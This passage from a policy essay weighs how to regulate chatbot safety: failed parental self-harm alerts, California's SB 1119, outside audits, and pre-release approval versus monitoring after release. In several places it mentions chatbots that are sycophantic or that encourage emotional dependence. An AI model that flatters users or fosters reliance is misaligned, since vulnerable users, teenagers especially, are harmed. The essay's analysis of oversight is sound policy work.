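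The most informative result is that no parental alerts arrived when testers discussed suicide and similar dangers on more than a dozen linked accounts. If alerts worked a fraction p of the time, the chance of seeing none on 12 accounts would be (1 − p)¹², which is about 5% when p is 22%. Alerts therefore probably work less than 22% of the time in conversations like these. This estimate assumes that alerts failed independently on each account, but a single technical fault could have blocked them all. OpenAI's reviewers may also have decided that some chats showed no immediate danger.

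SB 1119 may not fix this. Lecher reports that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the final text lets a company that finds a credible and imminent threat connect the child directly to a crisis line instead.

Common Sense Media tested the finished product, including the filters and parental alerts that OpenAI leaves out of many of its own tests. But adults posing as teenagers can't show how often real teenagers run into a fault, and they usually can't start testing until the product is released. An auditor with access to internal records could check a version before release and see which test results the company left out of its system card.

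Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had voluntarily agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. The deadlines concern internal controls in general and don't single out psychological harm, so auditors may not examine that harm unless the minimum standards, due by January 31, 2027, include it.

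Even California's audits will mainly check whether a company has followed its own policies and the law. A company with careful paperwork could pass while its chatbot still encourages dependence. To prevent this, auditors would have to rerun a sample of the company's tests and add some that the company hasn't seen.

### Approval before release, or monitoring after it?

Drug companies have to show that a medicine's benefits outweigh its known risks before they can sell it. A similar rule for chatbots would stop a company from treating an inconclusive result as permission to launch. OpenAI released HH despite its testers' unease, and GPT-5.1 Instant despite worse scores on mental health and emotional reliance. An agency with no growth target might have refused both. A rule that applied to every company would also protect the cautious ones, because competitors couldn't gain users by skipping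 tests.

But approval would catch fewer problems than it does with medicines. A trial the size of a typical drug trial would be far too small to detect a modest rise in emotional reliance, so an agency would have to depend largely on offline tests. An agency without its own test for sycophancy could have approved HH too.

Delay also does harm. A six-month review of OpenAI's October 2025 update, which greatly improved ChatGPT's scores on hard mental health conversations, would have kept the worse version in use until April 2026. An agency would also have to either review even small edits to the system prompt or let some harmful changes through.

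Supporters of lighter rules would rather have companies disclose more and fix documented harms. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, recommends transparency, targeted safeguards and better parental controls. It warns that nearly 100 state bills could create conflicting rules without protecting children much. Monitoring can find rare and slow harms that no trial before release would detect. The Undark essay calls for records, open to independent reviewers, of when a chatbot detected a risk, what it did and where it failed.

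Reporting begins only after people get hurt, and it protects nobody if the reports lead to no action, as rofecoxib's history suggests. For chatbots sold as mental health care, *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Grando and Solomonides, 2026) calls for both clinical validation and monitoring after release. That seems right, because a company that promises a medical benefit can reasonably be asked to prove it.

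For general-purpose chatbots, it makes more sense for regulators to approve the release process than to approve every version. The FDA already lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI get a plan for future changes approved in advance and then make those changes without a new application. A chatbot company's plan could set the tests, the largest acceptable decline on each, the size of the live experiment and the conditions for a rollback. The company would file its results before each launch and report serious harm afterwards.

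A regulator would also need the power to order a rollback quickly. Fast rollbacks weaken the case for long reviews before release, but only if someone outside the company can force the company to roll back an update. Under California's new law, the Attorney General would first have to persuade a court.
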